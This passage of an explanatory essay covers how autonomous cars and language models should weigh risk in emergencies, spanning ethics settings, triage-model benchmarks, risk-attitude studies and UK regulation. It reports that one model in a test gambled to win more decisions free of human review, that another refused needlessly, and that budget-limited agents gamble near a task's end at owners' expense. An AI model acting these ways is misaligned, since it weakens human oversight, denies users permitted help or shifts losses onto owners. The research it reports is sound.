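*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes giving passengers a similar choice about crashes. A dial in the car would range from altruistic, which puts other people's lives first, to egoistic, which puts the passenger's life first, with an impartial setting in between. The passenger would set it before the trip and could change it if, say, a child was on board.

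In a more precise version, the passenger's life has a weight x between 0 and 1, and a third party's life has a weight of 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death and takes the option with the lower result. Suppose x is 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying falls to 70%, going straight scores 0.28 and the car goes straight, although with equal weights it would still swerve.

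The main argument for the knob is legal. A driver who saves his own life at somebody else's expense may be able to plead necessity. Many legal systems might refuse that defence to a programmer who makes the same choice in advance, because the programmer is in no danger. Contissa and colleagues think that a passenger who sets the knob could use it, because the passenger's own life is at stake. The defence would not cover every setting, such as x = 0.95, at which the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to avoid a 10% chance of killing its passenger. Contissa and colleagues want the law to decide how much selfishness is acceptable, and they agree with Lin (2014), in *Here’s a Terrible Idea*, that a manufacturer whose knob allows an illegal choice should be liable too. They also expect selfish passengers to pay more for insurance.

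On the way to hospital, the knob is most likely to change the car's speed when speeding would help the passenger least. Suppose that all the extra danger at 60 mph falls on the cyclist. On the earlier figures, speeding to hospital with a suspected heart attack prevents about 1,000 deaths for each one it causes, so the car should speed at any x above about 0.001, which covers nearly every passenger's setting. With a broken arm, the ratio is only 1.4 to one, so the car should speed only if x is above about 0.42. An impartial passenger's car would then speed, while a slightly altruistic passenger's would keep to 40 mph.

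An essay in Quartz defends user control by comparing it with medical consent. It treats the tunnel dilemma, with the child in the road, as an end-of-life decision that should belong to the passenger, just as a decision about chemotherapy belongs to the patient. The comparison works for insulin, but refusing chemotherapy does not put a child in danger. The child in the road has as much at stake as the passenger and cannot change the setting.

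### Why personal settings can leave everyone worse off

In 2017 the ethicists Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that personal settings would be bad even for the people who choose them. In their example, summarised in *Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), one car carries two people and another carries one, and each person is equally likely to be in any of the three seats. The cars meet in a situation where the people in one of them must die.

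If every car must minimise deaths, only the person travelling alone dies. If every car protects its own occupants, who dies depends on which car's software controls the outcome. Suppose each car's software is equally likely to do so. Half the time, the car with two occupants saves them and one person dies. The other half of the time, the car with one occupant saves that person and two die. The average is 1.5 deaths, so each person's chance of dying rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

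Everybody would therefore prefer all cars to minimise deaths. But suppose one person, Johanna, can choose her car's setting privately. If the others' cars minimise deaths and hers is selfish, she dies only when she is alone and the other car controls the outcome, which has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Her chance of dying under each of the other combinations can be calculated in the same way.

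| Johanna's setting | Everyone else minimises deaths | Everyone else is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Selfish | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Johanna is safer with the selfish setting whatever the others do. The same is true of everyone else, so they all choose it and end up with a 1/2 chance of dying when they could have had 1/3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the government should impose one setting on all cars. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, quotes their rule: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

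The game leaves out the possibility that a mandatory setting might put people off autonomous cars. Contissa and colleagues cite surveys from 2015 in which people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers. Most also seemed to oppose a law requiring the first kind. If such a law made people keep driving themselves, it could cause more deaths in ordinary crashes than it prevented in these rare dilemmas.

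Bracanović objects to both kinds of setting because a car that sacrifices one person to save others treats that person merely as a means. Bracanović would prefer the car to have no rules for choosing between lives. That may be possible for a last-second swerve but not for speed, because a car has to travel at some speed, and 40 mph also puts the cyclist and the patient at risk.

Gogoll and Müller's argument does not require a fixed speed limit either. Their rule would require a car to speed for a real heart attack if that was the patient's best chance, because fewer people would die. The dilemma arises again if passengers can decide what counts as an emergency. On an errand, by the earlier figures, the added danger at 60 mph outweighs the three minutes saved by about five to one. But if less than a fifth of that danger falls on the passenger, she still gains by pressing the button. If every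 passenger presses it, most of them will probably be worse off.

### When an override is defensible

Whether to allow an override depends mostly on who bears the risk. When the user bears nearly all of it, as with insulin, the manufacturer needs a strong reason to refuse an override, such as evidence that users badly misjudge the danger. When bystanders bear much of it, the user's wishes are not enough, because the bystanders' interests also count. The override then has to reduce total harm, and its designers have to keep people from using it outside emergencies.

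Checking afterwards is one way to discourage misuse of an override. A robotaxi could record when the passenger declared an emergency, how fast it drove and whether she went into the hospital. The hospital could confirm, with her consent, that she had reported chest pain. This would be a better safeguard than Washington's ration, which applies equally to medical emergencies and trivial reasons for hurrying. The ethical knob would be much harder to police, because a selfish setting has no visible effect until someone is about to die.

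Competence depends partly on practice. A person with diabetes sees the effect of a new target within hours and can adjust it the next day. A passenger with chest pain will probably use an override once in her life, while frightened and without a clear view of the road. She can report her symptoms and ask for the hospital, but she is in a poor position to choose a speed.

So a defensible override for a robotaxi would let the passenger declare an emergency and leave the driving to the car. As with Tidepool Loop, her choice would apply only within limits. The car could exceed the speed limit only on the way to a hospital, by no more than a fixed amount, and only while it estimated that the danger to others was low. A remote assistant could speak to her and check whether an ambulance would be quicker, but the car should not wait for an answer if the line was busy.

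Even then, a passenger cannot press the button if she has collapsed, and will not press it if she mistakes her symptoms for indigestion. In either case, an override would help only if somebody else, or the car, detected the emergency.

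## Can a system that reads context replace fixed thresholds?

A car that noticed emergencies by itself would not need a button or a list of every emergency its developer could think of. Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can often interpret images too, make such a car more plausible. A model could connect the words "my chest hurts and my arm feels heavy" with cabin camera footage of the passenger sweating, without a rule about either. Military researchers have already tried to give software this kind of judgement to decide who gets medical care first.

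### Matching software to a medic

In the Moment is a research programme on triage, which means deciding which casualties to treat first. It is run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. DARPA (2022) planned three and a half years of work, starting with small units and moving on to mass casualties. Experienced medics often disagree about such cases, so there is no agreed answer for software to learn. The programme instead tries to make software decide as a particular trusted medic would. This is the proxy model again, except that the software represents the medic, not the patient.

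Researchers first have to describe the medic in numbers. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) presents an early set of test scenarios based on attributes from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. Each scenario tests one attribute, such as risk aversion, and each answer is labeled high or low for that attribute. *ALIGN* (2025) lists the other attributes as protocol focus, fairness, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism.

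Changing the prompt can be enough to change the software's priorities. In an example from *ALIGN*, a thief and the person who tried to stop him are both hurt, and the thief's injuries are worse. The unmodified model treats the thief first, but with a prompt that favours moral desert, it starts with the other person. *DecisionFlow* (2025) also uses a prompt to set risk aversion, by describing a decision-maker who wants to minimise uncertainty. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* describes another method, in which a language model scores each option against the attributes.

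*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making* (McVay, de Visser and colleagues) reports results from 64 American military medical staff, most of them combat medics. By then the programme was measuring four attributes: how much a medic considers whether patients are to blame for what happened, favours their own unit, protects their own safety, and searches for more casualties instead of staying with the current ones. Of these, personal safety is the closest to a risk attitude.

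The researchers built a profile of each participant from their answers to a set of scenarios. The participant then saw decisions from software that matched the profile, software that clashed with it, and an unmodified baseline, and rated how much they trusted each. The alignment score measured how closely the software's decisions matched the participant's own. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as the willingness to delegate a difficult decision, so participants also chose which decision-maker they would delegate to.

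They chose the matched software over the baseline 85% of the time, but they had to pick one of the two decision-makers, so this is not evidence that medics would rather delegate than decide for themselves. The correlation between alignment and trust ratings was only about 0.22, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. British medics took part in similar trials in October 2025 and learned only afterwards that they had been judging AI. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* announced the trials without giving results.

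None of this shows that software matched to its user's priorities saves more lives. A medic who favours their own unit would get software that does the same, and would probably trust it more as a result. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a decision to delegate should also depend on how accurate the software's beliefs are and what actions it can take. Software with the husband's priorities could still mistake indigestion for a heart attack, and that mistake would be much more dangerous if the software could drive at 60 mph as well as call an ambulance.

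### When the operator's instructions don't foresee the emergency

Most language-model agents follow instructions from several parties at once rather than representing one medic. The company that trains the model sets general rules, the operator adds instructions for its own product, and the user makes requests within those. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the arrangement of company, operator and user a chain of command, and calls the operator the "developer". OpenAI argues that if its models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

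Suppose a robotaxi operator puts a language model in the cabin and tells it to discuss only the route, the temperature and the music. A passenger then says her chest hurts. If the model followed the instruction literally, it would change the subject.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lets an operator narrow what Claude helps with, but when a life is at risk, Claude should still point the user to emergency services or give basic safety information. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a section headed "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm", which thezvi lists in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. That section asked models to do this only through what they tell the user.

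OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that more capable models need judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. That judgement should lead to the same result in the cabin, because an operator who wrote a rule about music almost certainly did not intend it to keep a sick passenger from getting help.

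These provisions guarantee a minimum of help, but they do not raise the maximum risk the system may take. Telling the passenger to call 911 endangers nobody. If the operator has also told the model never to exceed the posted limit, a model that follows the chain of command should keep to 40 mph.

### Missed emergencies and false alarms

The minimum is only useful if the model recognises the emergency. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product. ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

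The first figure is less reliable than it looks. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that it comes from four cases, each in 16 variations. They gave the basic version of those cases to six other models. With the original exam-style prompt, the models under-rated 17% of the emergencies. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer in their own words, the models under-rated 50%. But all of those under-rated answers told the patient to see a doctor the same day, which the scoring counted as one level below an emergency.

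In another of their experiments, on a severe asthma attack, the effect was reversed. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 trials when it had to pick a letter from A to D, and in all 25 when it could write freely. A regulator who relied on one format could therefore pass or fail the same model depending on which format they chose.

Hua and colleagues tested 11 models on 123 cases in which a patient reveals information in stages. The table shows four of the results from when the models were given a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. "Urgent" means the patient needs care the same day or sooner. HuatuoGPT-o1 is an open medical model.

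| Model | Urgent cases missed | Other cases treated as urgent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% | 8.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.3% | 6.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 56.9% | 0.5% |

These rates can be used to estimate q, the chance that an alarm is real. Suppose that one in ten passengers who say they feel ill needs urgent care (an invented figure). About 38% of GPT-5.5's alarms would then be real, compared with 54% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but Opus would miss more of the people who needed help. Both values are far above the 3% for Austin's sleeping passengers. Developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates are probably out of date. But as long as models make mistakes, somebody will have to decide whether missed emergencies or false alarms are worse.

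The most common failure was not asking a question when that was the right response. The models asked in only 33.5% of those cases. A question can help distinguish a dizzy person who also has weakness on one side and needs an ambulance from one who has skipped lunch, quickly recovers and may only need to eat. In a car, asking takes a few seconds and the car can keep driving towards the hospital in the meantime, so there is little excuse for not doing it.

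Models can also rely on something like a checklist. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that chatbots under-rated 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies, recommending an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. In these cases, the chatbots often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly, but justified the lower rating by saying that a standard marker, such as active suicidal intent, was absent. A written rule based on the standard markers would have led to the same mistake.

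### How steady are models' attitudes to risk?

A model that recognises a heart attack still has to decide how much risk the emergency justifies, and its answer should not depend on the wording of the question. Older models did poorly on this. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) tested how well two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, simulated people's choices between lotteries. The simulated attitudes to risk differed between English and Chinese prompts, and were generally more cautious than those of the real people.

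Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, ran a more thorough test on newer models. They offered a 50% chance of 20 tokens or a sure amount between 5 and 15, and looked for the sure amount at which each model switched. They then tried 37 rewordings of the prompt and 31 versions with an extra sentence that should not have mattered. Leaving out the most extreme fifth of the results, the switching point of GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did not move at all, and that of Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly moved. Claude Opus 5's moved by about 0.9 tokens. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but its figures measure spread, so a larger number means less stability.)

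This steadiness seems to arise because newer models increasingly calculate each option's average payoff and choose the larger one, which gives the same answer however the prompt is worded. Mikaelson and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol often did this even in realistic scenarios with legal or ethical complications. In one scenario, an AI system could either accept a fixed share of decisions to make without human review or gamble on a larger share. GPT-5.6 Sol calculated that the gamble gave more autonomy on average, and took it.

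Opus 5 paid more attention to the circumstances. As the manager of a teachers' pension fund, it chose a certain return of 6% a year over a gamble averaging 7%. It explained that the fund had fixed obligations and that a shortfall would hurt retired people who could not make up the loss. This explanation may not be the real cause of the choice, but it is sensible, and a simple comparison of average returns would ignore the harm it describes. So among these models, the one that responded most to context also varied most in its attitude to risk when the wording changed. A developer who wants a model to respond to context and stay consistent across wordings cannot assume that a model that does one will do the other.

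A system can also be too cautious. Opus 5.5, the next version, refused so often that Mikaelson and colleagues worry models are moving towards extremes, with some refusing needlessly and others sticking to averages whatever the situation. A car that refused to choose between driving on and meeting an ambulance would not help the woman with chest pain.

Test results may not carry over to higher stakes. As the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to accepting about 8% less than that value in exchange for certainty, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from accepting about 10% less to 24% less. This shift may be reasonable, since many people also become more cautious as stakes rise, but an operator who tested a model only on everyday decisions would learn little about how it would act in a medical emergency.

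Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. They gave six models and 100 people three tasks: flying a drone, rating patients' urgency and investing money. Each participant first rated the danger, so the researchers could distinguish misjudging a risk from being willing to take it. Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest across all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money, so an operator who had tested it only on patients would have wrongly expected it to fly cautiously. The models also covered a much narrower range of risk attitudes than the people, so a very cautious or very bold user might find no model that matched.

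### Agents that can lose only so much

The way a task is set up can also change an agent's attitude to risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) studies agents that must stop when their budget runs out.

In their example, an agent has $1 and can pick one of two coins in each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin pays $10 or costs $10, with equal probability. Suppose there is one round left. For an owner who has to pay any debts, silver leaves $2, while gold leaves either $11 or a debt of $9, an average of $1, so the owner prefers silver. But the agent's account stops at zero, so for the agent gold leaves either $11 or nothing, an average of $5.50. An agent that maximises its own total picks gold, and if gold loses, the owner has to pay the remaining $9.

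With three rounds left, gold is still the agent's better opening choice, averaging $6.88 against $6.50. With ten rounds left, staying in the game is worth more, so the agent picks silver. Jarne Ornia and colleagues proved a more general version of this pattern. Agents with little budget left tend to gamble near the end of a task. When the end is far off, they can become too cautious and pass up good options to avoid being cut off. Agents with a large enough budget choose the option with the best average.

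Increasing the penalty for the bad outcome doesn't work, because an agent can't lose more than it has. An agent with $1 would lose only $1 whether the gold coin could cost $10 or $1,000. The owner can instead reward a safe alternative more highly, if one exists.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the coin game to five language models. The three that could reason at length (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) picked gold when the game had three rounds and silver when it had ten. When told to answer quickly, they picked silver in the three-round game too. The two models without extended reasoning always picked silver. The experiment used only a handful of prompts on models from early 2025 and told them to maximise their returns, so it illustrates the theory more than it tests it. But it suggests that better reasoning can make this problem worse.

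A driving agent could have the same incentive if its score counted only what happened during the trip. A crash would end the trip, so the cyclist's years of disability would not count. The incentive to take risks would be strongest when the agent was already close to failing, for example when its passenger was about to die.

### What a regulator could certify

Even so, a language model has an advantage over a table of exceptions, because it can respond sensibly to an emergency that its developer never imagined. It can also find alternatives to speeding, such as asking whether anyone nearby has a defibrillator.

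It is hard to show in advance that a system that reads context will judge well. An inspector can easily check a fixed speed limit, but to check a model's judgement they would have to test it on a sample of the ways frightened people describe their symptoms. The results could change with the answer format, the stakes or the next version of the model. Driving models trained end to end raise a similar problem.

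*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) adds that most medical tests of LLMs begin with a case that someone has already organized. Real patients decide what to mention and leave out, and other people influence them. In the ChatGPT Health study, when family or friends played down the symptoms, the odds of a different recommendation in borderline cases were almost 12 times as high, and most changes were towards less urgent care. The confidence interval was wide, from about 4 to 37, but even the lower end is a large effect.

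So if the husband told the car that his wife only had indigestion, it might not treat her condition as an emergency. A healthy passenger who was late for a flight could learn which symptoms made the car hurry and claim to have them. A heart monitor would help in both cases, but for chest pain the car mostly has to rely on what people tell it.

### Judgement inside a fixed limit

A developer can keep much of the benefit of reading context and limit the damage by letting the model judge the situation within limits it cannot change. For the robotaxi, the model could talk to the passenger, choose the hospital, call the ambulance and request a higher speed. Separate software would decide whether the road was clear enough, and a simple monitor would stop the car from exceeding the posted limit by more than 20 mph. The monitor would work the same way whether or not anyone was ill, so an inspector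 could check it almost as easily as a fixed 40 mph limit.

Suppose that on one trip in 200,000, the passenger is having a heart attack and speeding is the best option. By the earlier estimates, saving three minutes on those trips prevents about one death per 280 million trips overall, while driving at 60 mph instead of 40 adds one death per 2.8 million trips made at the higher speed. The model could therefore speed on up to about 1% of all trips, nearly always by mistake, before it did more harm than good.

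If 60 mph were 100 times as dangerous as 40, the model could acceptably speed on only about one trip in 4,100. Suppose 1% of passengers mention feeling ill and the model wrongly treats 16.5% of them as urgent, as GPT-5.5 did in the *CARE-Bench* test. It would then speed needlessly on about one trip in 600, which is acceptable under the first estimate of the danger but about seven times too often if 60 mph is 100 times as dangerous. Both calculations depend on a speed cap, because without one a confused model could drive at 90 mph.

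The limit has to be enforced outside the model, because a model can misread a limit in its prompt. Stating the limit clearly in the prompt still helps. Mikaelson and colleagues found that models were most consistent in scenarios with an explicit threshold, such as a level below which a bridge would close. Rewording these scenarios shifted the models' choices by 0.01 to 0.06 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 in similar scenarios where the model had to work out why a low result would be bad. An external limit also works where a penalty fails, because it removes the reward instead of trying to outweigh it.

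Other designs let users change the thresholds. *Integrating Wearable Sensor Data With an AI-Based, Protocol-Flexible Triage Platform* proposes a system for combat casualties in which a language model works with thresholds for vital signs such as pulse rate. Medics could edit those thresholds in real time without changing the software. That suits a trained medic who can examine the patient, but letting a robotaxi passenger edit the speed cap would give the passenger an override.

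Anthropic's constitution applies a similar structure to conversation. It mostly relies on Claude's judgement, because rules often don't cover the situations that arise, but it lists a few things that Claude must never do, whatever an operator or user says. Anthropic considers rules more predictable and harder to manipulate, so it keeps them for the gravest cases. OpenAI's revised Model Spec also leaves judgement to the model within firm boundaries. In both cases, the company that trains the model sets the boundaries, and an operator can add tighter limits.

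For the robotaxi, somebody would likewise have to choose the 20 mph figure, decide how clear the road must be, and set how many false alarms are acceptable for each heart attack the model catches. A language model could suggest figures for all three, but if it could also change them, there would be no fixed limit left. The developer or operator would make these choices unless a regulator made them first.

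## Who sets the acceptable level of risk today?

Governments have begun to set some of these limits. British ministers are deciding how well a driverless car must drive before they authorise it. Their draft rules require the car to keep to the speed limit, but do not cover a passenger having a heart attack. Developers still make most of the smaller choices, such as how short a gap the car may pull into.

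### When may a driverless car break a rule?

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2018) opened the British debate. The two commissions, which advise on law reform, asked how to turn road rules written for people into rules for software. Even a speed limit is hard to program. In an American experiment they describe, 52 programmers each wrote code to count how often a driver had broken the limit during a drive of just over an hour, and their counts ranged from zero to 932. The programmers had allowed different amounts of leeway and disagreed about when one offence ended and the next began.

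The commissions also saw a danger in making a car follow rules too strictly. They loosely compared such a car to a public official who rigidly applies a policy without considering the facts of the case, which English law does not allow. They therefore asked for views on mounting the pavement, exceeding the speed limit and edging through a crowd of pedestrians, all of which careful drivers occasionally do.

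British law already has an emergency exception for driving on a footpath. A court cannot convict a driver who proves that he did it to save life, put out a fire or deal with a similar emergency. An ordinary driver who speeds to hospital has no such exception and has to plead necessity. The commissions say English judges have been wary of that defence.

The commissions' question about speed covered only small excesses over the limit. Police guidelines suggest a fixed penalty only when a driver exceeds the limit by at least 10% plus 2 mph, and the commissions asked whether a driverless car should ever use that tolerance. On the road to the hospital, it would allow about 46 mph. The woman with chest pain would save about 70 seconds over six miles, compared with three minutes at 60 mph. By the cube rule used earlier, she would get 39% of the time saving for 22% of the added danger, so the first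 few miles per hour over the limit save the most time relative to the danger they add. But the commissions were considering speeding for other reasons, which were to pass a hazard quickly, avoid sharp braking where the limit drops, and keep traffic moving.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Automated Vehicles* (2019) reports that the 123 answers on whether automated cars should be allowed to speed were evenly split. The Parliamentary Advisory Council for Transport Safety argued that a car should not need to speed out of danger, because its developer should have programmed it to avoid danger. Transport Systems Catapult, a research agency, warned that any tolerance above the speed limit would become the new limit as manufacturers competed for customers. On the other side, Transport Canada pointed out that a car moving more slowly than surrounding traffic can also cause crashes.

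Nobody wanted driverless cars to go much faster than the limit on ordinary roads, at least for now. The International Underwriting Association was willing to let a car speed up to overtake safely, but not because a passenger asked. That would rule out the woman's request, although the association was probably thinking of people in a hurry.

In a survey of 2,201 members of the motoring organisation RAC's opinion panel, 68% would let a driverless car exceed the speed limit within the police tolerance to keep traffic flowing, 75% to avoid braking too sharply, and 85% for safety. The panel is made up of motorists, so the results are a poor guide to what cyclists think. Support rose with the importance of the reason, which suggests that many of these motorists would also accept a car slightly exceeding the limit in response to a heart attack.

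Answers about mounting the pavement followed a similar pattern. Of 124 respondents, 56% would let a car do so to make way for an emergency vehicle, 52% to avoid a collision and only 37% to keep traffic moving. The people most exposed to the danger were less willing. In a poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 28 people, or 80% of those who answered, said a driverless car should never mount the pavement. The Metropolitan Police thought that the software should always obey the law and that any departure should be left to the person in charge of the vehicle. This could work in a private car with a licensed driver on board, but nobody in a robotaxi is in charge of it.

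Edging through pedestrians was the least popular idea. About 60 of 125 respondents were strongly against it, and about 30 argued for it, mostly with conditions. The main argument in favour came from Charles Fox, a researcher who uses game theory to study how pedestrians and driverless cars interact. He argued that if people know a car will always stop, they can take priority over it every time, so the car needs a small but credible chance of not giving way. In 2018 the commissions had mentioned a fear that groups of pedestrians might surround a car and trap it. A single man trapped Doug Fulop's Waymo. Waymo's rule for people standing close to its cars matches what most of the British respondents who took a side wanted, but the company itself applied the rule to Fulop.

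### Ministers or manufacturers?

Many respondents did not want companies to make these choices. The commissions had asked whether developers should have to publish their ethics policies, and 61% of 115 respondents said yes. Others objected to the question because they thought the government should write the policies. Transport Systems Catapult expected manufacturers to use ethics as a selling point, for example by offering cars that cut in more aggressively to save time. Fox reported that, in informal conversations, a car maker known for an assertive and masculine brand had shown some interest in making its cars drive in a way that matched that image.

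Some developers agreed that the government should decide. Wayve, a British company, said it could not, as a developer, put a value on human life, and expected any ethics policy to follow from national law. FiveAI wanted the government to set high-level principles that reflected public values. A trade association for car dealers disagreed and thought competition would improve manufacturers' ethics.

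FiveAI and Volvo wanted to keep some discretion over particular manoeuvres, such as whether a given car should ever mount the pavement. The commissions also thought that regulators could not write a precise rule for every situation, because nobody can foresee them all. They suggested a forum, similar to one in Singapore, where developers and regulators would work out how existing rules apply to driverless cars and report back to the public.

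The commissions finished their review in 2022. In a summary published by the Scottish Law Commission, they concluded that how safe these vehicles should be depends on which risks the public will accept, and called this "a political question, best taken by ministers". They recommended that the transport secretary publish a safety standard.

### Ten draft principles

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that the vehicles make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The transport secretary must pay particular attention to the principles when assessing whether a vehicle can drive itself safely.

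The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set out a draft for consultation on 17 June. Its ten principles are that self-driving vehicles should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code, including speed limits;
2. keep control of the vehicle at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards, with "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action" to avoid or reduce harm;
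4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group;
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk;
8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive themselves only within their design limits;
10. take account of the place where they operate.

The draft does not rank these principles the way a rulebook would. If a child runs into the road and the car can only avoid the child safely by crossing a solid white line, traffic law may forbid the crossing while "contextually appropriate action" may call for it. Most people would want the car to cross the line, and ministers probably would too, but a developer cannot confirm this from the text.

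The first principle clearly requires 40 mph on the way to hospital. The third could support 60 mph only if a heart attack counts as a hazard, and "hazard" in the draft seems to refer to hazards on the road. The department considered a principle on passenger wellbeing but decided against one because it thought other parts of the system should handle such risks. For example, companies that run cars with nobody in charge on board will need a licence and will be responsible for problems during a trip. The licence could require them to answer a sick passenger's call within seconds, but it would be an odd place for an exception to the speed limit.

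The tenth principle makes an exception even less likely. If a developer compares a car with human drivers, or trains it on their driving, the data should represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and "follow traffic rules". The husband who speeds to hospital breaks a traffic rule and is probably distracted, so he is not the careful and competent driver that ministers have in mind, although a jury might still acquit him.

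The Act is slightly looser than the draft. It treats a vehicle as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Ministers could still reasonably refuse to authorise a car programmed to speed on one trip in 200,000, even though it would commit very few infractions, because its developer would be planning to break the law, not just running a small risk of doing so.

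The regulator may have some room for leniency after an incident. The department suggests that the regulator could use the principles when deciding whether to investigate or impose a sanction. This is a little like the discretion of a police officer who stops the husband, but the developer would have to risk relying on it in advance, for a whole fleet.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, the date given in the government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The main responses published since then support the draft but disagree about how exact it should be. ITS UK, an association for transport technology, asks for clear definitions and objective metrics in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). techUK, a trade body for technology companies, asks for more guidance in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the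 government*, but wants officials to apply the principles flexibly and judge behaviour in context. Clinch and Chamberlayne report in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that the law firm wants stronger duties. It objects that being "considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists is a weaker requirement than driving carefully and competently.

TechUK's approach would leave the most room for a medical exception and more of the decision to whoever programs the car, at least until an official judged the result. ITS UK's approach would set clearer limits, but somebody would have to write the exception down before any car could use it.

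By October the department was analysing the responses. TechUK expected another consultation around the turn of the year, on the rest of the regulatory framework. Parliament must approve the final principles, and the government expects the full framework in place in the second half of 2027, so there is still time to settle how the first and third principles fit together.

### Why ministers did not choose a number

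Some people asked the department for a numerical target, such as cars having a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or being as safe as the best drivers. The department declined, mainly because nobody could show that a new car had met the target.

Its argument is easy to check with the earlier estimate of one fatal accident per million hours of human driving. To be 95% confident that a fleet does better than that, a regulator would need about three million hours of driving without a fatal accident. A hundred cars, each driving ten hours a day, would take just over eight years to reach that total. Less serious collisions are more common, so they could be compared sooner, but the department was worried about that comparison too. Collision rates differ between types of road, local data can be sparse, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. In any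 case, ministers have to decide before the cars are on the road, when collision figures are not yet available.

The department therefore wants to test behaviour. It reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers are. People at its public workshops also tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics. However, the department found no agreed definition of "careful and competent", and some respondents to its earlier call for evidence thought that one might be impossible.

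For systems that keep a car in its lane, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering using as its benchmark a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. British agencies have similarly adapted the framework that their own examiners use. An examiner can judge whether a car chooses sensible gaps without anyone stating the highest acceptable probability of a collision. But examiners mostly see ordinary driving. If they never test a car with a sick passenger, their approval doesn't show how it would respond to one.

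### A limit for the fleet and a limit for the manoeuvre

Other authorities have been more willing to give a number. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, a tenth of the estimated rate for human drivers. Demonstrating that a system meets this figure would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or nearly three years for 3,000 cars driving ten hours a day.

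Even if a fleet met this standard, its passengers would not know whether the car would speed for them in an emergency. The European figure allows a risk of about one death per 67 million nine-minute trips. Suppose a fleet's cars drove at 60 mph instead of 40 only when a passenger was having a heart attack, on one trip in 200,000, and each fast trip added a one in 2.8 million risk of death. Averaged over all trips, the speeding would use about 0.01% of the allowance. If the operator instead sold fast rides to late customers, on one trip in 100, the speeding would use about 24%. An otherwise very safe fleet could meet the standard with either policy, although the second would endanger cyclists 2,000 times as often without saving any lives.

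A regulator who sets a limit for the fleet has therefore not decided how much risk a car may take in each manoeuvre. Somebody also has to set limits for individual manoeuvres, such as the highest speed on a given road, the shortest gap at a junction or the extra danger to a cyclist that a heart attack can justify. Traffic law sets some of these limits, which the first British principle would apply to driverless cars, and developers set most of the others.

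The same division appears in the draft United Nations regulation on automated driving systems, which many countries could use to approve vehicles. According to the Department for Transport, it requires these systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A manufacturer must also have a safety management system and present a safety case with evidence for its claims. Most limits on individual manoeuvres would be in that safety case, which officials would accept or reject. In June 2026 the department expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027, if countries adopted it.

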